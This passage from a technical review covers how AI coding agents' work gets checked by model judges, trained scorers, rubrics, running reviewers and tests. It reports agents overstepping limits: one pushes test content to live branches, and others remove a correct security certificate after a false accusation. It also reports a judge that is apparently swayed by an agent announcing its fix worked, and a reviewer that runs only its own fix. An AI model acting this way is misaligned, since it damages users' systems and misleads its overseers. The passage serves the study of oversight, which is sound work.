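Suppose GPT-6 Sol screened 100 merged results, 60 of them correct, with these median rates. It would accept about 47 correct results and 16 wrong ones, so 74% of what it accepted would be correct. For the other two judges, the figure would be about 67%, not much better than the 60% an operator would get by accepting everything. The verdicts were also somewhat unstable. When Li later gave the same judges the same patches, they repeated 88.5–92.4% of their verdicts.

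The false acceptance rates in the table range widely, and they tended to be higher for more capable agents. The agents' success rates ran from 20.0% to 77.6%. Li found that, for the same issues, the judges accepted failed patches from the more successful half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than those from the other half. The rank correlation between an agent's success rate and the false acceptance of its patches averaged 0.82, where 1 would mean the two orders match exactly. The judges also accepted more of the better agents' successful patches, but that rate rose more slowly, so they were worse at telling good patches from bad ones for better agents. A majority vote of the three judges did not remove the differences between agents.

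False acceptance was 38 to 48 points higher, on a fitted line, for issues that no other agent solved than for issues that every other agent solved. Li had expected wrong patches to be most convincing on widely solved issues, since they might be near misses. The result suggests that judges of this kind are weakest when a strong agent attempts a hard problem, which is when an operator most needs the check.

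A follow-up on the same 250 issues tested eight configurations of OpenHands, another agent program, and found the same link with ability, with an average correlation of 0.94. Neither result shows why the link exists. Stronger agents may make subtler mistakes, but the study did not test this.

This matters to anyone who uses a judge to decide whether a new version of an agent is better. Li had each of three judges compare 20 pairs of versions, mostly successive releases. In eight of the 60 comparisons, the judge reported an improvement that the tests could not confirm. In one pair, the newer version's solve rate was 0.4 points lower, but two judges put it 8.0 and 9.6 points ahead.

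An operator might hope to measure a judge's errors once and correct for them afterward. If the judge accepts a share *q* of all work, and *a* and *r* are its false acceptance and false rejection rates, the share of work that is really correct is

$$c=\frac{q-a}{1-a-r}$$

For GPT-6 Sol, *a* is 0.40 and *r* is 0.222, so the denominator is 0.378. Suppose the operator switches to a stronger agent whose work is 60% correct, but the judge accepts 50% of its failures instead of 40%. The judge then accepts about 67% of all the agent's work, and the formula with the old rates estimates that 71% is correct. The small denominator magnifies any change in the judge's errors. Across the 60 comparisons, correcting with the older version's rates increased the average error from 3.8 to 19.5 points.

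Li found no clear evidence that judges accept more incorrect patches when they also read the agent's final message. The study used 21 agents and 100 issues, and showed the judges each patch in three ways: alone, with the agent's final message, and with the same agent's message about a different issue. Compared with the patch alone, adding the agent's message about the same issue changed false acceptance by −1.5, −0.5 and +0.6 points for the three judges, and chance could explain all three differences. The results make an average increase of more than about 3.5 points unlikely. A false report is probably more dangerous when the judge has no patch to compare it with.

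These rates all assume the test results are correct, but tests wrongly accept some patches and wrongly reject others. Li therefore gave GPT-5.5 the developers' fix and tests and had it review a sample of patches. It disagreed with the tests on 41 of 175 failed patches that most judges had accepted (23.4%), and on 86 of 175 successful patches that most judges had rejected (49.1%). Adjusting for these disagreements lowers average false acceptance by only 2 to 4 points and barely weakens the link between false acceptance and ability. But GPT-5.5 may make the same mistakes as the judges, and Li had no human labels to check it against.

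### Learned scorers and rubrics

Training a model on past work with known test results can make it a better judge. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) collected transcripts of coding agents, labeled each as a success or failure by running tests, and trained a model to read a transcript and answer YES or NO. The score is the probability of YES relative to NO. Choosing among several attempts by this score raised Qwen3-Coder-Max's success rate on SWE-bench Verified from 67.0% to 74.6%.

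Choosing among attempts is easier than deciding whether to accept one. Two early versions of the scorer were almost equally good at choosing, with gains of 4.7% and 4.5%, but one was much better at separating successes from failures overall. The weaker version often gave high scores to failed attempts and low scores to successful ones, so no cutoff would have worked well. A completion gate usually has to accept or reject a single merged result, and even the best of 32 attempts may be wrong.

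AUC is the usual measure of how well a scorer separates right from wrong. It is the chance that a random correct patch scores higher than a random wrong one, so guessing gives 50%. *Dockerless* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) raised the AUC by having the judge search the project. The system first writes a few questions, such as where the fix should take effect and what else it could break. Separate agents look for the answers in the project's files without running anything, and the judge then decides. On patches from SWE-bench Verified, the AUC was 81.0%, compared with 75.9% for GPT-5.4 as an ordinary judge and 66.7% for the best earlier trained scorer. However, the system also reads a reference patch, which the shop's main agent doesn't have.

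Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, managed without one. An agent explores the project and writes a rubric, a list of yes-or-no criteria for this one task, each with a weight from 1 to 3. Another model then marks each criterion as met ($s_i=1$) or not ($s_i=0$), and the patch's score is the weighted share it meets:

$$S=\frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

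For the shop, a short rubric might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Met by the merged shop |
|---|---|---|
| An upload clears the cached prices it changes | 3 | no |
| Only staff can upload a spreadsheet | 2 | yes |
| The checkout code stays as it was | 1 | yes |

The merged shop scores 3 out of 6, or 0.5. The rubric catches the stale price only because its author noticed the cache while exploring the project.

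These rubric scores had an AUC of 88.6%, though on different patches from those in *Dockerless*. Using the rubrics to pick one of 16 attempts by Qwen3-Coder gave a successful patch on 54.2% of issues. Picking with tests that an agent had written for the same issue succeeded on 49.0%, and picking at random succeeded on 39.6%. So a judge that only reads can beat an executable check if the check is poor.

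### Reading with the answers at hand

A model's verdicts agree best with test results when the model can read the tests and a correct solution. In *Agentic Code Reasoning*, Ugare and Chandra (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 an agent's patch, the reference patch, the tests and the whole project, but did not let it run the project's code. It had to predict whether the agent's patch would produce the same test results as the reference patch. A template required it to state what each patch changes and trace each test through the code before answering. On 200 patches, half of them correct, it was right 93.0% of the time.

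The template makes the model check things it would otherwise assume. In one Django task, two patches shortened a year to two digits, and one of them called `format()`. Without the template, the model assumed this was Python's built-in function and judged the patches equivalent. With the template, it searched the file and found that Django defines its own `format()` there, which crashes when it receives a plain number. Even with the template, the model sometimes failed to trace the code fully, guessed what an outside library did from its function names, or found a real difference and dismissed it.

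Searching and tracing account for only part of the accuracy. A single call with the issue and both patches, but no searching, was right 86.0% of the time. The median rates of the judges that saw only the issue and the agent's patch would give an accuracy of 60% to 69% on an evenly split set. The models and patches were different, but this suggests that the reference patch helps more than access to the project does.

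Live systems usually lack these aids. Nobody has a finished bulk update to compare with the subagent's version, and if tests exist, the main agent can normally run them. Ugare and Chandra wanted to train agents without setting up a working environment for every project, and they acknowledge that needing tests limits the method. A judge of this kind also misses any errors that the tests miss. If no test reads a price after a bulk update, the judge could correctly predict that every test will pass, and customers would still see stale prices.

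### Judging work outside coding

In other applications, the result may be a changed setting, a saved document or a database row. In *OpenComputer*, where agents operate desktop programs, coded checks agreed with human graders more closely than a model judge did. The checks read saved files, databases or a browser's debugging interface, which can reveal errors that a screenshot doesn't show. The comparison somewhat favors the checks, because it included only tasks whose outcomes a program could inspect.

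A model also helped debug the checks. For each application, the researchers ran about 15 practice tasks and compared a model's verdict on each criterion with the coded check's. When the two disagreed and the check was wrong, their system revised the check and reran it on the same final state.

Judges can also apply a stricter standard than the operator intended. Li had four models judge customer-service conversations from tau-bench, a benchmark that grades agents by the final contents of a database. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rate on the retail tasks was 9 points higher than GPT-4o's by the benchmark's grading, but 17.8 points lower by the verdicts of GPT-6 Sol, one of the judges. The agents' instructions included a rule against calling a tool and writing to the customer in the same turn. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke this rule in every conversation and GPT-4o did so far less often, but the database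 doesn't record these violations. GPT-6 Sol cited the rule in 31.7% of its rejections of Claude's successful conversations and in none of its rejections of GPT-4o's. The prompt had asked whether the agent followed the policy, so the objection was fair. An operator who cares only whether the right order was changed needs to state that in the prompt.

### What a reader can find that tests miss

A model can compare the work with the whole request, including the parts that no test covers. The shop's owner asked for staff to be able to change prices. If every test logs in as staff, the tests will pass even if any visitor can upload a spreadsheet. A model that goes through the request phrase by phrase can look for the code that checks who is uploading and find that it is missing.

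Raghavendra and colleagues examined patches that had passed the tests but scored below 0.7 on the rubric. They had GPT-5 check each failed criterion against the developers' fix and tests, and it judged 54% of the failures useful. In the useful cases, the patch had most often missed the root cause of the bug or an unusual case. The other 46% were unhelpful, for instance because the rubric required one particular fix. Similarly, when GPT-5.5 reviewed test-passing patches that most of the judges in Li's study had rejected, it agreed with the judges on about half. In both studies a model decided which objections were valid, so the true shares are uncertain.

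Unnecessary edits are also easy to see in a list of changes, and patches that passed the tests still lost points on the rubrics for them. These edits matter because they caused some of the wrong but accepted patches that Wang, Pradel and Liu found. But the rubrics were sometimes too strict about where a fix belonged, and even the developers' own patches lost points for this.

Tests of behavior can't detect poor structure that leaves a program's behavior unchanged. In Microsoft's table study, a reader would have seen at once that one agent had written no library. Similarly, merged work from two subagents may contain two functions that round prices, and every test passes because both work. If the owner later changes the rounding rule and a developer updates only one copy, the product page and the checkout will show different prices. A reader who sees both subagents' changes together can spot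 the duplicate before that happens.

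## Reviewers that run the program, and how to combine them with tests

A reviewer that can use the running shop bases its verdict on how the shop behaves, though it may still misread the request or test the wrong things. When it finds a fault, it can give the main agent the steps to reproduce it.

### How the reviewer works

*Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes complete instructions for a reviewer that runs the program. The reviewer starts with an empty conversation and receives the task, the code changes and access to the agent's workspace. Some versions also receive the agent's transcript. The reviewer may run anything but must not change the agent's work, and it keeps its own test scripts in a temporary folder.

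The reviewer first lists every requirement and gives each a weight from 1 to 3. It must also identify where a solution could look right and still be wrong. It then tries each item through the interface a user would use, works out the expected result from the request instead of the agent's code, and records what happened. If one of its own tests crashes, it has to repair and rerun that test before drawing any conclusion. For the shop, the record might look like this:

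| Requirement | Weight | What the reviewer did | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers see new prices | 3 | Opened a page showing 100, uploaded a price of 80, reloaded | The page still showed 100 | Not met |
| Only staff can upload | 3 | Sent an upload without logging in | The server refused it | Met |
| One upload changes hundreds of prices | 3 | Uploaded 300 rows and read the database | All 300 matched | Met |
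| Repeat views skip the database | 2 | Counted database lookups over two views | One lookup | Met |
| Customers can pay the new price | 3 | Nothing, for lack of a payment account | Nothing | Unverified |

The reviewer may approve the work only if it has seen the requirements met. Taken strictly, this rule would block the shop even after a subagent fixed the cache, because no subagent can create the missing payment account. A system should therefore handle "unverified" separately from "not met" and ask the owner to supply what is missing or accept the risk.

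If the reviewer objects, the agent receives the unmet requirements and any other feedback, then repairs the work. In Zhang and colleagues' standard design, the system accepts the repaired version without a second review. Their results therefore measure how much one round of criticism improves the work, not how often the reviewer's verdicts are right.

### Seventeen designs compared

Zhang and colleagues tested 17 designs of four types:

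- Two put an instruction to run and check the work into the initial prompt.
- Three sent reminders after edits, because agents rarely checked one edit before making the next.
- Eight were completion gates that sent the agent back to its own work once.
- Four used an independent reviewer.

Five of the gates prompted the agent to check its work. The other three sent it a message that an automated check had found the task incomplete, although no such check had run.

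Seven models attempted 31 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1 and about 30 from SWE-bench Verified, three times each. Without any of these designs, they solved 55.1% and 70.9%. The table shows average gains in percentage points, and costs as multiples of the cost without the design:

| Type | Terminal-Bench gain | SWE-bench Verified gain | Terminal-Bench cost | SWE-bench Verified cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
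| Initial instruction | 1.2 to 3.3 | −1.1 to 3.9 | 1.03–1.08 | 0.93–0.94 |
| Reminders | 3.5 to 5.4 | −0.3 to 3.6 | 0.90–1.12 | 0.85–0.89 |
| Gate that asks for a check | 0.7 to 4.8 | −0.5 to 4.1 | 1.13 (best design) | 1.20 (best design) |
| Gate that claims failure | 2.1 to 6.0 | 4.1 to 6.2 | 1.60–1.76 | 1.48–1.56 |
| Independent review | 5.9 to 9.5 | 3.9 to 6.6 | 1.13–1.25 | 1.00–1.04 |

Independent review gave the largest gains on Terminal-Bench. On SWE-bench Verified, the best gate nearly matched independent review but cost about 50% more. Review was cheap partly because the reviewer for every model was Qwen3.7-Plus, which costs about a sixth as much per input token as the most expensive models in the study.

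The gates that claimed failure gave no information about what was wrong, yet they improved the results on average. After one version of the failure message on Terminal-Bench, agents typically took 12 to 19 more steps, and they changed files in 86–96% of runs. Nearly half of the work on that benchmark was initially wrong, so many of these agents had something to fix. If most of the work were already correct, the same message would mainly send correct work back to the agent.

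Three runs show what an independent reviewer adds. In one, MiniMax-M2.5 had to write a search pattern that finds dates in log lines containing an IP address. The agent's own tests passed, but the pattern found nothing when the reviewer tried a line with the date before the address. In another, Qwen3.7-Max had translated a COBOL program into Python and compared the two on several transactions. When the reviewer tried a payment larger than the buyer's balance, the Python version wrote a minus sign that COBOL leaves out, which made the record one character too long. Both agents fixed the faults and passed the hidden tests. In the third run, the reviewer correctly found that a program did not finish cleaning up after a cancellation, but the 45-minute limit ended the run before GLM-5.2 could fix it.

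Agents can damage their own work while checking it. After one gate, Kimi-K2.7-Code tested a deployment by pushing sample content to the live branches, left the content there, and failed the task. A reviewer of the shop should therefore upload its test prices to a copy of the database.

More review helped up to a point on Terminal-Bench. One round with one reviewer scored 62.7% at $0.47 per run. A second round after the repair raised this to 65.6% at $0.61, and four rounds reached 66.1% at $0.77. Four separate reviewers in a single round scored 65.8%, about as well as four rounds, for $0.62, because the agent could address all their objections at once. But a second round lowered Kimi-K2.7-Code's score from 60.7% to 58.3%.

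### Uneven gains across models and visual tasks

Zhang and colleagues also tested visual work, with 18 tasks such as building a playable brick-breaking game or a 3D lamp that customers can configure. Raters from a company data team compared each result with one produced without checking, and did not know which was which. Two of the four review designs here required the reviewer to render the result and look at it. The last column below gives the net preference, the percentage of comparisons won minus the percentage lost. All figures are rounded averages over the four review designs tested on each benchmark:

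| Working model | Terminal-Bench gain | SWE-bench Verified gain | Visual net preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Max | 15 | 1 | 7 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 10 | 4 | 84 |
| GLM-5.2 | 4 | 2 | 12 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 9 | 5 | 15 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Kimi-K2.7-Code | 4 | 17 | 3 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 8 | 9 | 12 |

Scores improved in 45 of the 56 combinations of model, review design and coding benchmark, stayed the same in 6 and fell in 5. On SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek V4-Flash gained nothing on average, and GLM-5.2 lost 3.4 points with one of the designs. Kimi-K2.7-Code accounts for much of the average gain on that benchmark. Without it, the average gains for the four designs are 1.9 to 4.8 points instead of 3.9 to 6.6. One extra solved run changes a model's score by more than a point, so small differences between models may be due to chance.

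In the visual comparisons, the four review designs had an average net preference of 13.2 to 23.8 points, compared with −3.2 for both the instruction and the reminder and 2.7 for the gate. Much of this came from Qwen3.8-Max, which gained 71 to 92 points from review, far more than any other model. The other six models averaged about 4 to 13 points. Requiring the reviewer to look at the rendered result helped on average, and it helped more when the reviewer had also received the agent's transcript.

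Reviewers that received the transcript did better on Terminal-Bench, no better overall on SWE-bench Verified, and worse on the visual tasks. They also cost 29–43% more to run on the two coding benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues recommend giving the reviewer only the task and the changes by default.

Reviewers can also make work worse. In Xiang and Zhang (2026), *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, the reviewer received a programming problem and a draft solution but could not run tests. Claude Opus 4.7's reviews raised the pass rate of GPT-5.5's drafts from 71.6% to 89.7%, but GPT-5.5's reviews lowered the pass rate of Claude's drafts from 91.4% to 82.8%. An operator should therefore test a particular pair of models before relying on it.

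### An evaluator with a browser, and Codex's goal mode

Anthropic describes a system of three agents that builds whole web applications. A planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a full specification, and a generator builds one feature at a time. An evaluator then clicks through the running application with Playwright, a tool that controls a web browser, and tests the server and the database. Before work on a feature begins, the generator and the evaluator agree in writing on what will count as finished. They agreed on 27 criteria for the level editor in a game-making program. The evaluator also scores the work's depth, function, appearance and code quality, and sends the work back if any score is low.

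With Claude Opus 4.5, a single agent built a game maker that looked plausible, but the characters in its games did not respond to input. The three-agent system produced playable games at more than 20 times the cost. This single comparison doesn't show how much the evaluator contributed, because the planner had also expanded the one-sentence request to 16 features.

The evaluator was too lenient at first. It found real problems but dismissed them as minor and approved the work, and it rarely tried unusual cases. The system's developer read the evaluator's logs for verdicts that seemed wrong and revised its instructions over several rounds. Even then, the evaluator missed bugs in features that took many steps to reach.

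After Claude Opus 4.6 came out, the developer stopped evaluating every feature and moved the evaluator to the end of the build, because it was unnecessary on tasks that the newer model could do reliably alone. The evaluator still found gaps in harder work. In a music program, for example, it found that users could not drag clips along the timeline and that the record button changed its appearance without recording anything. Both models are now well behind the best available, so a current model can probably do more without an evaluator.

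OpenAI's *Prompting* describes a simpler arrangement for Codex, in which the text of a goal is both the starting prompt and the criteria Codex uses to decide whether the task is complete. The page mentions no separate reviewer, unlike Anthropic's documentation for the similar command in Claude Code. OpenAI therefore recommends goals with a specific outcome, a measurable target or test criteria. One example is to move a program from JavaScript to TypeScript so that it compiles in strict mode without the catch-all type `any`. A compiler can confirm most of that, but a program could meet this goal and still behave differently from the original, so the goal should also require the old tests to pass.

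### What test results add to a reviewer's judgment

When a reviewer sees test results, its accuracy depends on the quality of the tests. In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) had six models review GPT-5.4's work on SWE-bench issues. Given organized but unchecked notes about each submission, GPT-4.1 rejected 69% of the wrong submissions and 62% of the correct ones. Given the official test results, GPT-4.1 and GPT-OSS-120B each judged all 122 submissions correctly. Three of the other four models also improved on both error rates. Qwen-2.5-72B caught more wrong submissions than before but still rejected 47% of the correct ones.

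The official tests also determined which submissions counted as correct, so these results show whether a reviewer can use a decisive answer. Some models still made mistakes. In every false rejection the researchers examined in a related set, the reviewer wrote that the official tests had failed when the evidence showed they had passed. If a test settles the question, ordinary code should read the result.

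A live system has no official tests, so Guo and colleagues also had a model write tests and kept those that failed on the old code. When one of these tests still failed on the patched code, the patch was wrong 82% of the time. A pass provided almost no evidence that the patch was correct, because 30% of patches that passed were correct, about the same share as among all submissions that changed any code. In the full procedure, Llama-3.1-8B, a small and old model, judged the cases the automatic checks left undecided. It caught 76% of the wrong work but rejected 66% of the correct work.

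Showing reviewers example runs helped less. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, asked six recent models to review short Python and Java programs and showed them the results of running the examples in the written requirement. False rejection fell by 1.5 percentage points, from about 16%, and false acceptance fell by 0.5 points, from 0.8%. However, many programs that the benchmark labeled correct turned out to have defects, and after Farrag corrected the labels, chance could explain the drop in false rejection. Examples in a requirement usually show ordinary cases, which a faulty program often handles correctly.

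A reviewer that is allowed to run code may not run the program it is reviewing. Farrag gave the Codex agent, with GPT-6.2 Astra, 300 short programs to review and let it run Python. It accepted none of the 157 faulty programs but rejected 26 of the 143 labeled correct. It ran commands in 171 reviews, and in 168 of those it wrote its own fix first and ran only that. It ran the submitted program once. The instructions had asked for a fix, which may explain this, but running the fix can't show whether the original was faulty. The main agent should check the reviewer's log to confirm that the reviewer ran the delivered version.

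### Tests and a learned scorer together

The clearest measurement of combining tests with model judgment comes from using both to choose among several attempts at one task. In *R2E-Gym*, Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) had a 32-billion-parameter model attempt each SWE-bench Verified task 26 times. A single attempt succeeded on 34.4% of tasks. At least one of the 26 attempts succeeded on 64.4%, which is the score a perfect selector would have achieved.

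One agent wrote tests for each issue, and each attempt's score was the number of tests it passed. Choosing attempts by this score gave 43.7%. A second model read each attempt's transcript and patch and estimated the probability that the patch was correct, and choosing by that estimate gave 42.8%. Combining the score and the estimate gave 51.0%.

The two methods have different weaknesses. For most issues, fewer than 20% of the generated tests distinguished the top-ranked correct patches from the top-ranked wrong ones, so many patches tied. A few tests were "toxic", meaning that they passed wrong patches and failed correct ones, like the earlier test that made a product free when its price cell was blank. Toxic tests were rare overall, but they made up as much as 10% of the tests for a small share of issues. The scorer seldom produced ties, but it relied heavily on the agent's account of its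 work. Without the transcript, the scorer's result fell from 42.8% to 37.6%. On one wrong patch, its attention was highest on passages in which the agent announced that the fix worked.

To combine the methods, Jain and colleagues keep only the attempts with the highest scorer estimates, discard any that do worse on the old regression tests, and add the estimate to the number of generated tests passed. An invented case with three attempts, of which the system keeps two, shows the effect:

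| Attempt | Tests passed | Scorer's estimate | Combined score | Actually correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 0.20 | dropped | no |
| B | 8 | 0.85 | 8.85 | yes |
| C | 8 | 0.60 | 8.60 | no |

A would win on tests alone, perhaps because of a toxic test. The scorer removes A and then breaks the tie between B and C. Without the initial selection, the combination reached 49.8% instead of 51.0%. With only the old regression tests and the scorer, it reached 47.4%, so both kinds of test contributed.

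Later work has made scorers easier to build. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) use an ordinary model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, without further training. The model rates two attempts at a time on a 20-point scale, and each score is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. If it gives 15 a probability of 60% and 10 a probability of 40%, the score is 13. An ordinary judge would report only the 15, which leaves out the model's uncertainty.

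This method raised GPT-5.5's success rate on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 83.1% to 86.5% by choosing among five attempts. A perfect choice would have given 92.1%, so the method achieved 38% of the possible gain. On SWE-bench Verified, it chose among three attempts, one from each of three models, and raised the average from 76.1% to 78.2%. A perfect choice would have given 84.4%, so it achieved 25% of the possible gain. Jain and colleagues' combination achieved 55%, but it chose among many more attempts, and those attempts were weaker.

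### What two checks accept together

A completion gate has to accept or reject a single merged result, and adding a check can make it better or worse. The test gate in the first section accepted 95% of correct results and 30% of wrong ones. Suppose the operator adds a reviewer that accepts 85% of correct results and 35% of wrong ones, and requires both to approve. Out of 100 merged results, 60 are correct:

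| Gate | Correct results accepted | Wrong results accepted | Share of accepted results that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests alone | 57 | 12 | 83% |
| Reviewer alone | 51 | 14 | 78% |
| Both, with independent errors | 48.5 | 4.2 | 92% |
| Both, if the reviewer accepts every wrong result that the tests accept | 48.5 | 12 | 80% |

If the reviewer's errors are independent of the tests' errors, the reviewer removes about two thirds of the 12 wrong results that pass the tests, but the gate rejects about 12 of the 60 correct results instead of 3. In the last row, the reviewer catches only wrong results that the tests had already rejected. It still rejects some correct ones, so a smaller share of the accepted results is correct than with tests alone.

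To see where the reviewer starts to help, let *u* be the share it accepts of the correct results that pass the tests, and *v* the share it accepts of the wrong results that pass them. The share of accepted work that is correct is

$$\frac{57u}{57u+12v}$$

This is higher than the 57/69 from tests alone only if *v* is smaller than *u*. Here *u* is 85%, so the reviewer has to reject at least two of the 12 wrong results that pass the tests. Its overall error rate doesn't show whether it will. Li's false acceptance rates for judges that only read, for example, are for patches that had failed the tests, which a test gate would reject anyway, so an operator should measure the reviewer on wrong work that passed the tests.

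The tests and the reviewer are likely to make overlapping errors if the same model writes the tests and reviews the work, because it may misread the request the same way twice. Their errors may also overlap if the reviewer sees the test results and defers to them. Seeing the results can improve the reviewer's own verdict but reduce what it adds when the work must already pass the tests. It therefore seems better to have this reviewer look for cases the tests do not cover, though none of these studies evaluates that approach directly.

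Retries weaken a reviewer just as they weaken held-back tests. If the reviewer accepts each wrong attempt with a probability of 35%, the chance that it accepts at least one of three independent wrong attempts is

$$1-0.65^3\approx 73\%$$

If each attempt must also pass the tests and the errors are independent, the chance falls to 28%. These figures are only a guide, because an agent that keeps revising until the reviewer approves will mostly fix the faults the reviewer can detect.

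Asking the same reviewer to evaluate the same result several times may help only a little. Kwok and colleagues found that averaging 16 evaluations instead of using one raised the share of pairs ranked correctly from 74.7% to 77.5%. Averaging *K* independent evaluations divides the variance from random error by *K*, but it doesn't correct a mistake that the model makes every time. Requiring unanimous approval from several reviewers causes more correct results to be rejected. With four independent reviewers like the one above, only 52% of correct results would pass.

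### When a reviewer rejects correct work

When the combined gate rejects correct work, it goes back to an agent, which may break it. In Farrag's study, 17.5% of the fixes that reviewers proposed for supposedly correct programs failed the tests or did not run. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, found much more damage when they falsely blamed agents for later problems. In one case, a manager blamed a correct security certificate for a fault. The agent found no replacement and recognized that removing the certificate would take down the secure site, but removed it anyway. Across 14 models, agents damaged correct work in up to 60% of runs after such accusations.

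Mao and colleagues designed these accusations to depend on facts outside the agents' workspace, so the agents could not check them. A reviewer of the shop can make its objection checkable by sending the exact upload, the expected price and the observed price. The agent can then repeat those steps before changing anything, as Qwen3.7-Max did with the COBOL program. If the fault doesn't appear, the agent should return the objection to the reviewer instead of editing the code. None of these studies measures how much damage this rule would prevent.

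### Which check should decide what

Tests and reviewers are good at different things, so a system can divide the requirements between them:

| Kind of requirement | Example in the shop | Deciding check | Supporting check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specified behavior | An upload changes the price customers see | Tests of the merged program | A reviewer looks for untested cases |
| Regressions | The checkout still charges the right tax | The full old test suite | A reviewer checks whether a failing test is out of date |
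| Completeness | Every part of the request exists and works | A reviewer that uses the shop | Tests for each listed requirement |
| Visual quality | The upload page is clear and readable | A reviewer that views the page, then a person | Automated screenshots |
| Maintainability | Prices are rounded in only one place | A reader of the code with written standards | Formatting and style tools |

For specified behavior, the evidence supports using both tests and reviewers that run the program. A passing generated test is weak evidence of correctness, and reviewers that ran the program found cases the working agents had missed. When a reviewer finds a fault, the main agent should add a permanent test for it, so that catching it in later versions doesn't depend on a reviewer. This last recommendation is an inference that these studies didn't measure.

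The old suite's results should settle whether a change caused a regression, because the suite catches faults far from the edited files and agents often dismiss failing tests as unrelated to their work. In R2E-Gym, old regression tests also improved the choice among patches. Letting a reviewer identify outdated tests is a reasonable way to limit false rejections, but none of these studies measured how well reviewers do it. The shop's owner should confirm any decision to treat a test as outdated if it changes what customers pay.

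Some evidence supports having a reviewer check completeness. Wang and colleagues found that, in projects agents took over midway, builds and regression tests can pass even when the requested feature doesn't exist. Anthropic's evaluator found controls that looked finished but did nothing, although Anthropic doesn't report what share of such gaps the evaluator missed. The reviewer's list of requirements should come from the owner's original request, not from the subtasks.

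Blinded raters generally preferred the visual quality of reviewed work, but one model accounted for much of the average preference. The raters also compared two versions, which is easier than deciding whether one version is good enough. Leaving the final decision to a person is a judgment about taste, with some support from Anthropic's experience. The developer regularly preferred a middle version of a design to the last one, even though the evaluator's scores generally rose over successive versions.

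The evidence for automatic checks is weakest on maintainability. METR's maintainers rejected some working patches only for code quality, so behavioral tests can't determine whether a patch is maintainable. A model can apply a project's written standards, as in FrontierCode, but we lack independent figures on its accuracy. Until an operator has compared the model's objections with those of the project's developers, it seems safer to have the model report a problem such as a duplicated rounding function to the developers than to let it block the release.
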